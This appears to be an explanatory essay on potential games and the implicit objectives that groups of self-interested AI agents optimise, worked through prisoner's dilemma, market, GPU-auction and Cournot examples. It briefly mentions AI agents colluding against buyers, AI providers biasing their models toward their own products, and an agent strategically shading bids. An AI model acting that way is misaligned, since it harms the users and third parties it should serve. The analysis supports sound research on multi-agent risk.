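# When groups of self-interested AI agents optimise an objective nobody chose

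## What it means for selfish agents to optimise something together

Some groups of self-interested agents behave as if one agent were maximising a single function. No member has that function as a goal, and often no member could write it down. It is called the group's implicit objective, and the members' selfish choices tend to increase it, or to decrease it if it measures a cost. The most exact version comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined this version, which they called a potential function, and worked out its main properties in *Potential Games* (1996). Economists have found similar functions behind the prices and purchases of competitive markets.

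The same mathematics applies to AI agents that work for different owners and adapt to one another. Many of these are LLM agents, which are large language models that observe a situation and choose actions in it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and warns that groups of agents could develop goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". A potential function is one way to define such a goal precisely.

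### Games and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each player, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of choices the players could make, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. A selfish player picks whatever raises its own payoff, which may measure money or freedom, but also the success of a charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), when the members of a group each rationally pursue their own goals, whatever those goals are, they may all achieve less than if they had not.

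Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the standard account of where self-interested players end up. He assumed that they act without collaborating or communicating, and looked for combinations of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. In such a combination, now called a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Without randomising there may be none. For example, if one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ, the loser always has a reason to turn its coin over.

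An LLM agent's "choice" takes some work to define. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) treats it as a whole policy, a rule that takes the agent's prompts and history and gives probabilities for every sequence of text it might produce. The set of such policies is enormous, so a model with two choices per agent leaves out nearly everything the agent could do and keeps only the difference the analyst cares about, such as whether it shares or withholds a file.

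### The prisoner's dilemma and its potential

The best-known game in the field has two choices per player and a potential simple enough to check by hand. In the encyclopedia's version, Tanya and Cinque have been arrested for a bank robbery and put in separate cells, where a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, the one who confessed goes free and the other gets a long prison sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on firearms charges. Game theorists call silence "cooperating", because it helps the other prisoner, and confession "defecting". Monderer and Shapley gave a game with this structure the following payoffs and potential.

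| Tanya's choice | Cinque's choice | Payoffs (Tanya, Cinque) | Potential | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defect | defect | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| defect | cooperate | 9, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| cooperate | defect | 0, 9 | 3 | 9 |
| cooperate | cooperate | 6, 6 | 0 | 12 |

A potential has to change by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice. If both players are cooperating and Tanya switches to defecting, her payoff rises from 6 to 9 and the potential rises from 0 to 3, so both gain 3. If Cinque switches instead, his payoff and the potential also rise by 3. If Tanya is already defecting and Cinque joins her, his payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the potential rises from 3 to 4. The same changes occur when Cinque is already defecting and Tanya joins him. The only other unilateral moves are these four in reverse, where each gain becomes an equal loss.

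The potential is highest when both agents defect, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, but the sum of payoffs is highest when both cooperate. In this game the two functions rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so every selfish move that raises the potential lowers the sum.

Yildiz (2024), in a set of MIT lecture slides also titled *Potential Games*, gives a decomposition that shows where the two differ. When a game has an exact potential, each player's payoff equals the potential plus a term that depends only on what the others do. Here that term is 6 if the other prisoner cooperates and −3 if the other defects. For example, Tanya's 9 as a lone defector is a potential of 3 plus 6, and her 1 under mutual defection is a potential of 4 minus 3. Her choice has no effect on her own extra term, so she has no reason to consider it. But her choice changes Cinque's extra term by nine points.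 This is an externality, an effect of one agent's choice on others that the agent does not bear, and it is missing from the function they jointly optimise.

### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Write P for the potential and uᵢ for the payoff of player i. P is an exact potential if, for every player and every fixed set of choices by the others,

uᵢ(new choice, others) − uᵢ(old choice, others) = P(new choice, others) − P(old choice, others).

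A potential game is one that has such a function. Some models of firms choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition) and of drivers choosing roads (congestion games) are potential games, so the class covers much more than two-person puzzles.

A weighted potential relaxes the condition by multiplying the right-hand side by a positive number wᵢ that can differ between players, which lets them count their payoffs in different units. Suppose Cinque's payoffs were all ten times larger. The values 4, 3, 3 and 0 would still work, with a weight of 1 for Tanya and 10 for Cinque, because neither prisoner's incentives have changed. But the sum of payoffs would now peak at 90, where Tanya stays silent and Cinque confesses, ahead of 66 for joint silence. Measuring how far a group's implicit objective lies from its total welfare therefore requires first deciding how one member's payoff compares with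 another's. Recognising the dilemma doesn't require this comparison, since both prisoners still prefer joint silence to joint confession.

An ordinal potential P has to match only the direction of each change, so it rises when a player's move raises that player's payoff, and only then. Yildiz shows that a small change to the prisoner's dilemma can rule out an exact potential but leave an ordinal one. In his version, joint cooperation pays 5 each, a lone defector gets 6 and leaves the other with 0, and joint defection pays 1 to the first player and 2 to the second. The number of defectors is an ordinal potential, with values 0, 1, 1 and 2. But suppose the players switch from cooperation to defection one at a time. If the first player moves first, the two gains are 1 and 2. If the second player moves first, they are 1 and 1. An exact potential would have to be both 3 and 2 higher at joint defection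 than at joint cooperation, which is impossible. Weighting the players' gains does not help either, because the second player's gain from defecting depends on what the first has done, while the first player's gain is always 1.

### Why selfish improvement comes to a stop

Suppose that players move one at a time, in any order, and only when a move raises the mover's payoff. In a game with a potential, each such move also raises the potential, so the group can never return to an earlier combination, where the potential was lower. A finite game has finitely many combinations, so the moves must end, and they can end only where no player has an improving move, which is a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley named this the finite improvement property. The proof uses only the direction of each change, so an ordinal potential is enough. The proof also shows that the game has an equilibrium in which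 nobody randomises, which Nash's theorem does not guarantee.

Games in general have no comparable guarantee. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no adjustment rule meeting a minimal set of conditions leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. A potential is one of the few features of a game that make equilibrium a reasonable prediction of where self-interested adjustment will lead.

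Even where the property holds, it puts no useful bound on the number of moves. For LLM agents, which have vast sets of possible policies, that number may be finite but too large for the guarantee to be of much use. The property also depends on players moving one at a time. Suppose two agents each choose one of two servers, and each earns 1 if alone on its server and 0 if they share. The game has an exact potential, equal to 1 when they are apart and 0 when they are together. If both start on the same server and switch at the same moment, they meet again on the other one, and they can repeat this indefinitely without the potential ever rising.

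### How much the potential pins down

An exact potential is unique up to a constant. Suppose P and Q are both exact potentials of one game. When a single player changes its choice, P and Q both change by the change in that player's payoff, so P − Q stays the same. We can get from any combination of choices to any other by changing one player's choice at a time, so P − Q is the same for every combination. In the prisoners' game, we could add 100 to each value, but the payoffs alone fix the gaps of 3 and 1. This is why we can speak of *the* implicit objective of a group with an exact potential. Ordinal potentials are much less constrained, because any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well (0, 1, 1, 50 for Yildiz's game), so the size of a gap has no meaning.

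Knowing the potential function isn't always enough to predict where the group will stop. Selfish moves end at a local maximum, a combination of choices from which no single player's change raises the potential, and there may be several of these with different potentials. An investment game in Yildiz's slides, with numbers filled in, has two. Each of two players may invest or hold back. If both invest, each earns 4; a lone investor loses 6; a player who holds back gets 0. The potential is 4 when both invest, 0 when one does, and 6 when neither does. Both players investing and neither investing are therefore equilibria. The global maximum, where the potential is highest, is the one where neither invests and both earn nothing, while the other equilibrium gives them 8 between them. If each player's return on joint investment rises from 4 to 7 and the lone investor's loss falls to 3, the potential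 becomes 7 for joint investment and 3 for none, so the global maximum is also the better outcome for the players.

Monderer and Shapley suggested using the global maximum to predict which equilibrium players will reach. Sandholm's *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (1997) describes later work by Lawrence Blume that supports this suggestion under a particular model of mistakes, in which players choose at random but favour better-paying options by a set formula. If players only take improving steps, the group can stay on the lower peak permanently, depending on where it starts.

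### Three functions that are easy to confuse

The implicit objective follows from the agents' incentives. Social welfare measures how well the participants do, and is the sum of their payoffs unless another weighting is stated. The designer's objective is what the people who built or deployed the agents wanted the whole system to achieve. Any two of these can agree while the third differs.

The prosecutor in the prisoners' story is a designer in this sense, having set the payoffs. Suppose the prosecutor wants as many robbery convictions as possible. There are none if both prisoners stay silent, one if only one confesses, and two if both do, so the number of convictions rises whenever either prisoner switches to confessing. This number is therefore an ordinal potential of the game. By acting in their own interests, the prisoners maximise the prosecutor's objective at the expense of their own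 welfare.

Engineers use the same freedom for more benign ends. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) discusses vehicles that choose which targets to pursue, where the designer wants the highest expected value of targets acquired. If a target is worth 8 and each vehicle succeeds half the time, one vehicle gives an expected value of 4 and two give 6. Under one standard rule, each vehicle at the target receives what the last arrival added, so a single vehicle gets 4 and two get 2 each. The potential under this rule equals the designer's objective, so it rises from 4 to 6 when the second vehicle joins, while the sum of payoffs stays at 4. This is harmless here because the payoffs are steering signals and no one's wellbeing depends on them. The sum would matter a good deal if the agents acted for paying customers.

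*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 paper on LLM agents, separates the functions in another way. Each agent earns revenue for the tasks it submits, and sending information to another agent costs nothing and earns nothing. The experimenters told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, so the designer's objective and social welfare are the same function. But an agent's own revenue is the same whether it shares information or withholds it, so any potential built from those revenues stays constant when an agent switches between the two, even though this choice matters most to the group. If the agents adopt the instruction as their own goal, total revenue itself becomes an exact potential. Which of the two payoffs describes the agents can be inferred only from their behaviour, and the experiment was set up to measure this.

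Welfare also depends on who counts as a participant. Hammond and colleagues class collusion as a separate kind of failure, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as in a market. Sellers that collude may raise their total payoff while leaving buyers, who aren't counted in that total, worse off.

### Four views of the implicit objective

One view is that the function a group of selfish agents optimises, called a potential, is close to human welfare, as in competitive markets or in the special class of games where Sandholm proved that the potential is proportional to total payoffs. A second view is that the function is often harmful because it leaves out the agents' effects on one another, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. A third, more sceptical view is that there is usually no such function, since the existence of a potential is, in Sandholm's words,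 "a rather strong requirement". A fourth view is that whoever sets the payoffs can choose the function. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) describes payments that make minimising the designer's overall loss the agents' common objective.

People who hold the first two views disagree mainly about the size of the effects on others that agents' own payoffs leave out. Sceptics question whether one function can describe the payoff changes of many different agents, even approximately, which both views assume. They also raise a practical objection to the designer's view, questioning whether anyone has enough control over the agents' payoffs, and enough knowledge of them, to set the function on purpose.

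All four share a difficulty when applied to AI agents, since a potential built from payoffs predicts nothing about agents that do not follow those payoffs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks the more general question of how far models of human behaviour apply to artificial agents. In the two games of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), LLM agents that had several rounds to plan for, and knew the game was not zero-sum, tried to maximise their total payoff and did not move towards Nash equilibrium. Whether learning agents climb a common function is therefore an open empirical question, and so is what happens when that function differs from the one their designers intended. If it does differ, people would want to recover it from the agents' behaviour, compare it with what they intended, and change it while the agents are running. Researchers have begun work on parts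 of this. *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives agents a way to compute an approximate potential together, each using only its own payoff information, and *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) tests whether showing LLM agents more of one another's behaviour makes the group better or worse off.

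## The view that competing agents do a planner's work

Economists have long argued that people who trade for their own gain can solve a problem that a well-meaning planner would otherwise have to solve. The optimistic view of AI agents extends this argument. If self-interested agents trade at market prices, the objective they implicitly optimise as a group may be one that people would endorse.

### What a market maximises

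Samuelson (1952), in *Spatial price equilibrium and linear programming*, treated finding market prices as a maximisation problem. He considered regions that trade one good and pay to ship it, and called the quantity their trade maximises "net social payoff". This is the most buyers would have paid for the units they get, minus the least sellers would have accepted for them, minus the cost of shipping.

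*Price Endogenous Modeling* (2023), a textbook chapter on the method, gives an example with a single market. When Q units change hands, the last buyer will pay 6 − 0.3Q and the last seller needs 1 + 0.2Q. These are equal at 10 units and a price of 3. A planner could find the same quantity without using prices by maximising total surplus, which is 5Q − 0.25Q². Its slope is 5 − 0.5Q, the gap between what the next buyer would pay and what the next seller needs, so every trade that benefits both sides raises the total. The slope reaches zero at 10 units, where the surplus is 25. Surplus serves as a potential here, although the traders respond to prices and not directly to one another's choices.

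The same chapter has a larger example in which the United States and Europe produce a good and also sell it to Japan. Maximising total surplus gives prices of 104.6 in the United States, 103.6 in Europe and 108.6 in Japan. The Japanese price exceeds each exporter's price by exactly the cost of shipping to Japan, which is 4 from the United States and 5 from Europe. The two exporters do not trade with each other, because their prices differ by 1 and shipping between them costs 3. Merchants who shipped goods wherever they could make a profit would produce the same prices, and none of them would need to know the total surplus.

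In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) compared such results to physics. A falling apple follows a path that minimises a certain integral, and physicists use this fact without thinking that the apple chooses its path. A maximum principle can likewise make a complicated economy easier to predict, but this alone does not make the maximum desirable. Samuelson described welfare economics as partly an attempt to work out what Adam Smith's "invisible hand" is supposed to be maximising.

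### The first welfare theorem

The standard answer is that a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Economists call this the first welfare theorem. To prove it, suppose some feasible alternative made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person could not have afforded their part of it, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's part must cost at least what they spent, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something more. The alternative therefore costs more at market prices than everyone's combined income. But that income comes from selling the available resources and from firms' profits, and no feasible plan is worth more than these at prices where firms already maximise profit, so no such alternative exists.

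The proof assumes that everyone takes prices as given, knows what they are buying and always wants more of something. It also assumes that there is a market for everything people care about, and that nobody's choices affect others except through prices. The last assumption fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where selfish choices lead both prisoners to confess, the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient.

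Efficiency is a modest standard, since an economy in which one agent owns everything can meet it. The theorem also has exceptions. In *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (2004), the economist Peter Hammond notes that an equilibrium can be inefficient in models with an endless succession of generations, even when markets seem complete. He adds that when the number of agents is finite, nearly all of them have some influence over prices, so it is doubtful that they would take prices as given.

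### Shadow prices in a fully automated economy

A result that goes back to the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich makes the comparison with a planner more exact. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies it to an economy where machines do all production and management, and people only consume. He assumes the economy's purpose is to maximise consumption weighted by market price, and asks whether that calls for central planning or competing agents.

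In his model, each production process k runs at a rate zₖ, which cannot be negative. The net output of good i is

xᵢ = endowmentᵢ + Σₖ zₖ (outputₖᵢ − inputₖᵢ),

and this cannot be negative either. Goods that reach consumers have a price pᵢ, at which people buy exactly the amount produced. Production may use up other goods completely, such as engines that go only into cars. These have xᵢ = 0, and McAllester sets their consumer price to zero. A plan is first-order optimal if no small feasible change to the rates would increase Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ at current prices.

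Kantorovich's result is that a plan is first-order optimal exactly when we can give each used-up good a "shadow price" λᵢ ≥ 0 such that every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Profits here count both kinds of price. To see why such prices guarantee optimality, consider any small feasible change. It changes the value of consumption by

Σᵢ pᵢ dxᵢ = Σₖ profitₖ dzₖ − Σᵢ λᵢ dxᵢ.

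Active processes add nothing to the first sum because their profit is zero. An idle process can only be switched on, and its profit is zero or negative, so it cannot increase the sum. In the second sum, the net output of a used-up good can only rise from zero, so subtracting this sum never increases the total. So no small change can improve the plan. The converse follows from the standard conditions for a constrained maximum, which attach a multiplier to each constraint. One constraint is that production cannot use more engines than exist, and its multiplier is the shadow price of an engine.

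Suppose an economy has 12 units of energy. An engine takes 2 units, and a car takes one engine and 1 more unit and sells for 9. The economy makes four cars. For both processes to break even, energy must have a shadow price of 3 and an engine a shadow price of 6. Now suppose someone invents a way to make a car directly from 4 units of energy. The energy would cost 12, more than the car sells for, so neither a profit-seeking agent nor a planner would use the process. If it needed only 2 units, it would cost 6 and earn a profit of 3. The economy would gain the same amount at current prices, because those 2 units previously produced two-thirds of a car, worth 6. An agent that knows the prices and its own process can make the planner's decision without knowing anything else about the economy.

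But the test covers only small changes. McAllester points out that a plan can pass it at a saddle point or even a local minimum, and that prices have to be measured again as production changes. A good that nobody makes yet has a consumer price of zero in this model, so a plan can also pass while leaving out something that people would pay a lot for. McAllester sets aside the greater weight of rich people's purchases, although he suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. This inequality matters more in his setting than in today's economy because, if nobody earns wages, ownership of the machines and any public transfers determine whose wants the economy serves.

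*A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026) applies similar ideas to a single AI deployment. It treats each LLM agent as a firm and the orchestrator, a program that routes tasks among the agents, as the only consumer. The orchestrator maximises a welfare function based on quality, delay and cost. Garnier states that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium is Pareto optimal. However, the existence proof finds a resting point of a rule that gives every route some probability, while the definition of equilibrium requires the routing with the highest welfare. Garnier asserts that the two coincide but does not show it. The model also has little bearing on selfish agents, because the designer chooses the welfare function directly and the agents have fixed abilities and no objectives of their own. Garnier lists agents that learn or act strategically as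 open problems.

### Markets weight people by their budgets

For one important class of markets, we can write the implicit objective down in advance. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods, and money has no use outside the market. If buyer i has budget Bᵢ and gets utility uᵢ from its purchases, the equilibrium maximises

Σᵢ Bᵢ log uᵢ

subject to the supply of each good. As Jain, Vazirani and Ye recount in *Market equilibria for homothetic, quasi-concave utilities and economies of scale in production*, Eisenberg and Gale gave this programme in 1959 for linear utilities. In 1961 Eisenberg extended it to any concave utility function that doubles when the buyer gets twice as much of everything.

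Suppose that two AI agents are buying 4 hours of time on a graphics processor (GPU). The richer agent has a budget of 3 and values each hour at 1. The poorer has a budget of 1 and values each hour at 10, perhaps because its task is more urgent. If the richer agent gets x hours, the market maximises

3 log x + log(10(4 − x)).

The 10 only adds a constant, log 10, so it doesn't change the location of the maximum, x = 3. At a price of 1 per hour, the richer agent gets 3 hours and the poorer gets 1. The total value is 3 + 10 = 13, although giving all 4 hours to the poorer agent would have produced 40. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because any extra time for one agent has to come from the other. With equal budgets, each agent would get 2 hours and the total would be 22, so inequality explains only part of the shortfall. The rest arises because the poorer agent can't turn the greater importance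 of its task into purchasing power.

Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that this kind of weighting is general. Under standard conditions, including concave utilities, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where each agent's weight is one divided by the extra utility it would get from a little more money. At equilibrium, an agent's extra utility from a good equals the good's price times the agent's extra utility from money. Multiplying by the agent's weight leaves just the price, which is the same for everyone, so a planner using these weights could not increase the weighted sum by moving goods between agents.

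If money matters less to people as they get richer, the weights favour the rich. Suppose we measure the GPU buyers' wellbeing by log uᵢ, so that doubling either agent's useful computing time counts equally. A little more money would then improve the richer agent's wellbeing at a rate of 1/3 and the poorer's at a rate of 1. The weights are therefore 3 and 1, the same as the budgets. In general, though, Negishi's weights depend on the equilibrium, so we can calculate them once we know where the market ends up, but we usually cannot use them to predict it.

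### How prices find the maximum

These results describe where a market could rest, and traders still have to get there. The traditional story is that prices rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when supply exceeds demand. Yun Kuen Cheung, Richard Cole and Nikhil Devanur showed that for a broad class of Fisher markets, this process is gradient descent, which means taking repeated small steps downhill on a function. In the GPU market, the function of the price p is

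f(p) = 4p − 4 log p.

Its slope is 4 − 4/p, which is the 4 hours supplied minus the 4/p hours demanded. At a price of 2, the agents want only 2 hours, so the price falls and f decreases from about 5.2 towards its minimum of 4 at a price of 1. A seller who cuts the price of unsold hours is therefore minimising f, even without knowing about it. The price steps have to be small, though. If the price starts at 0.5 and rises by the full excess demand of 4 hours, it jumps to 4.5, where f is about 12. Sceptics point out that in markets outside such special classes, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, so price adjustment may never settle.

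Online advertising has automated agents that fit this theory unusually well. Advertisers give a platform their budgets and what an ad view is worth to them, and pacing software scales down their bids so that the money lasts. Vincent Conitzer, Christian Kroer and colleagues analysed this for auctions in which winners pay their own bids. In what they call a first-price pacing equilibrium, each bidder multiplies all its values by one number between 0 and 1, nobody overspends, and anyone with money left over bids its full value. They showed that this equilibrium maximises a variant of the Eisenberg–Gale function,

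Σᵢ (Bᵢ log uᵢ − unspent moneyᵢ),

where uᵢ now includes unspent money. This is a clear example of working software with a known implicit objective, at least to the extent that real pacing systems reach the equilibrium.

The outcome changes if agents can keep unspent money. Suppose the richer GPU buyer values an hour at only 0.5. In the original Fisher market, it would still spend its whole budget and get 3 hours. With pacing, it bids no more than 0.5 an hour, and the poorer agent scales its bids down to the same level. Each then spends 1 to buy 2 hours, and the richer agent keeps the remaining 2 of its budget. The poorer agent's share doubles because the richer one would rather keep its money than pay more than 0.5 an hour.

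Taking prices as given is a substantial assumption, as the same example shows. The richer agent pays exactly what its hours are worth to it, so it gains nothing. If it bid 0.3 instead, and the poorer agent's software again scaled its bids down to match, the poorer agent's budget would buy about 3.3 hours. The richer agent would get the remaining 0.7 hours at 0.3 each and gain about 0.13. A capable agent in a small market could learn to do this, and the group would then no longer be maximising the known function. In a market with thousands of small bidders, an agent would gain much less by lowering its bid.

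### Competition between misaligned AI providers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, argue that competition is a reason for optimism about AI systems whose makers do not share their users' goals. Their main example is a doctor who can consult AI models from several drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. No single model is trustworthy, but a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so the biases cancel when the companies' interests are averaged.

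In general, let u(a, y) be the user's utility from taking action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the utility of provider i. Collina and colleagues assume that there are non-negative weights wᵢ adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In the drug example, equal weights make ε zero.

In one version of their model, each provider commits to how its model will behave, and the user then picks the model that serves her best. They prove that in every Nash equilibrium, her expected utility is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her. Suppose it fell short by more than 2ε. Any provider could then win her over by offering the perfectly aligned model. In equilibrium no provider would gain by doing so, so the weighted average of the providers' utilities would not rise. That average tracks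 the user's utility to within ε both before and after the switch, so her utility could rise by at most 2ε, which contradicts the supposition. In other versions the user consults all the models at once, and the guarantee needs further assumptions about what she could learn from a perfectly aligned model.

Providers with opposing biases are not enough if they ignore one another. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and her utility equals the sum of the lawyers' utilities. If each lawyer acts as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer describes half of guilty defendants as innocent. The judge's expected utility is then 5/3, which she could also get by convicting everyone without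 listening to either lawyer. If she knew the truth, she would get 2.

The experiments mostly test whether a weighted mix of models can match a user better than any one model does. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, an LLM with one prompt played the "human", and 100 rewordings of that prompt produced the AI providers. The best combination with non-negative weights had about 52% less mean squared error than the best individual provider. When the target was average human film ratings, the error fell by about 75%. A simple average did worse on films than the best individual provider, so the weights matter. On public opinion surveys, combinations of nine LLMs' answers matched individual respondents better than the best single LLM did. In small simulated markets with up to six providers, the user's utility in equilibrium was never below the theoretical bound, and going from one provider to two usually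 raised it significantly.

These results support the assumption less strongly than they might seem to. The theorem requires the mix to be close to the user's utility in every case, but the experiments measured average error. They also measured models' answers, which may be weak evidence of what the companies want the user to do. If every provider earns more when users talk to its model for longer, they all share a bias toward longer conversations, which can't be removed by reweighting the providers or adding more of the same kind.

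Different users also want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar guarantee can hold for every user at once if providers can offer each user a different model. Under the same alignment condition, if each provider must release a single public model, there are equilibria in which users learn essentially nothing useful. A provider may withhold information from everyone because of what a few users would do with it. The guarantee for public models requires stronger assumptions, including that each relevant provider's utility is roughly a non-negative mix of its users' utilities.

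### Harms and benefits without a price

Critics of the optimistic view object that agents affect one another in ways that no price reflects. Suppose each unit sold in the textbook market above does 1 unit of harm to bystanders. The market still sells 10 units, producing a surplus of 25 and harm of 10, for a net total of 15. The best possible total is 16, at 8 units sold, so the market achieves most of it. But if each unit does 4 units of harm, the best possible total is 1, at 2 units sold, and the market produces −15. The traders behave the same way in both cases, so we can't tell which case we are in by watching the market clear.

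Defenders of markets reply that someone can put a price on the harm. A charge of 4 per unit would make traders stop at 2 units, and total surplus after the charge would again measure what society gains. This works if whoever sets the charge knows the size of the harm. Agents could also bargain with the people they affect, and automating the negotiation might make that practical more often. But even a deal that would benefit both sides can fail when neither knows what it is worth to the other, because each has a reason to hold out for better terms.

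Missing markets can also leave benefits without a price. The LLM agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* earned nothing for sharing information. They would have had a reason to share it if they could have sold it. But a market for information has its own problems, because buyers may be unable to judge information before they have it, and sellers can't easily take it back afterwards.

### Unequal budgets

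Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, object to treating total surplus as social welfare, since trade produces losers as well as winners. In the three-region example, trade raises the American price from 87.5 to 104.6. Total surplus rises from about 7,506 to 9,194, but American consumers lose about 920 while American producers gain about 1,215. The producers could compensate the consumers and still gain, but nothing in the market makes them do so.

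The usual reply is that a society can redistribute money first and then let people trade. According to Peter Hammond, most Pareto-efficient allocations are market equilibria after suitable lump-sum transfers, payments that do not depend on what anyone does. In the GPU market, moving the richer agent's whole budget to the poorer one would produce the total value of 40. But whoever makes the transfer has to know that the poorer agent's task is worth ten times as much per hour. If budgets depended on what agents reported, each agent would have a reason to exaggerate, and the transfers would no longer be lump-sum.

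## The view that groups pursue ends their members do not want

The optimistic results about markets assume that agents affect one another mainly through prices. When agents affect one another directly, they can jointly increase a function that every one of them would prefer to be lower. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example, and some writers on AI risk expect groups of competing AI agents to face a similar situation.

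### Treating the potential as what a group wants

In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander used "Moloch", the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competitive pressures that nobody in particular controls and that perpetuate systems everyone in them hates. Van Merwijk (2020), in *Moloch games*, suggested a mathematical version of the idea. A Moloch game is a potential game under another name, and its potential is called "the Moloch's utility function". The new name expresses the interpretation that the potential describes the goal that the group's dynamics move towards, even against its members' interests, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

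Van Merwijk also defined a Moloch's preferences for games without a potential. The group "prefers" one outcome to another if a single player can gain by moving from the second to the first. In some games these preferences run in a circle, as when two players take turns turning over their coins, and one wants the coins to match while the other wants them to differ. Van Merwijk calls the Moloch of such a game irrational.

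Readers of the post disagreed about the interpretation. One saw no benefit in treating Moloch as an agent, since it is just the result of agents who want different things and will sacrifice a shared environment to get them. Another thought the definition too broad. If we raised the payoffs for joint defection in the prisoner's dilemma until both players liked that outcome best, the game would still have a potential, but the potential would be highest at the outcome that is best for both players. This reader wanted to keep the name for cases where the group reaches an outcome that none of its members like. Van Merwijk replied that the more basic problem is to define what it means for a society to want something, based on how its members behave. Economists already have terms such as "externality" for the ways the outcome can be bad for those members.

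A third reader pointed out that an agent controlling all the players would never get stuck at a local maximum, because it could move everyone directly to the best outcome. A group whose members move separately can get stuck, as when two investors both hold back because neither will invest alone. The potential therefore describes the direction of the group's moves better than it describes a goal the group will find a way to reach.

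### Payoff terms that do not affect incentives

The second reader's objection reflects a general fact about potentials. If a game has an exact potential P, we can add to each agent's payoff a term gᵢ that depends only on the other agents' choices. No agent can affect its own gᵢ, so P is still a potential of the new game, and the equilibria are the same. But this changes the sum of payoffs by the sum of the gᵢ, which can be as large as we like in either direction.

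In Monderer and Shapley's prisoner's dilemma, these extra terms are 6 when the other prisoner cooperates and −3 when the other defects. The table compares their game with one without the extra terms and one with −1,000 in place of the −3.

| Outcome | Potential | Sum of payoffs, no extra terms | Sum of payoffs, original game | Sum of payoffs, −1,000 in place of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both defect | 4 | 8 | 2 | −1,992 |
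| one defects | 3 | 6 | 9 | −988 |
| both cooperate | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Self-interested players defect in all three games. In the first game this is the best outcome for both of them, and in the last it is a disaster. We can't tell which game they are in from the potential, or from watching them follow their incentives. This is a problem for pessimists as well as optimists. The existence of an implicit objective is no evidence that it is harmful, so pessimists have to argue separately that the missing terms are large and negative.

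Even well-meaning agents can have objectives that leave out what other agents value. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund spends it. Each also values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar, and places no value on clean streets in the other town. Whatever the other fund does, each gets more of what it values by spending its money locally. If both do so, each gets 30,000 units, but each would have got 40,000 if both had given to the climate work.

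In the funds' implicit objective, a dollar for street cleaning in either town has a weight of 3 and a dollar for the climate has a weight of 2. But the climate dollar is worth 2 to each fund, so it is worth 4 to the pair. If there were ten funds, it would be worth 20 to them together and would still have a weight of 2. As more agents share an interest, the weight their separate choices give it becomes a smaller fraction of its value to the group.

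### What two competing firms maximise

Economists have studied the gap between a group's potential and its members' interests in markets with only a few sellers. In the standard model, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose that two firms produce q₁ and q₂ at no cost, and the price is 12 minus total output Q. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and the game has the exact potential

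P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

The table gives the results when the firms split the output equally. Consumer surplus is the value buyers place on their purchases minus what they paid, and total surplus is consumer surplus plus the firms' profits.

| Total output | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 | 45 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 48 |
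| 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 | 36 |

Joint profit is highest at a combined output of 6, the potential at 8, and total surplus at 12. Suppose each firm starts by producing 3. If one raises its output to 4, the price falls to 5, its own profit rises from 18 to 20, and its rival's falls from 18 to 15. The rival then does better by also producing 4, which raises its profit to 16 but lowers the first firm's to 16. The first move raised the mover's profit and the potential by 2 each, and the second raised them by 1 each, but together the moves left both firms with less profit than they started with.

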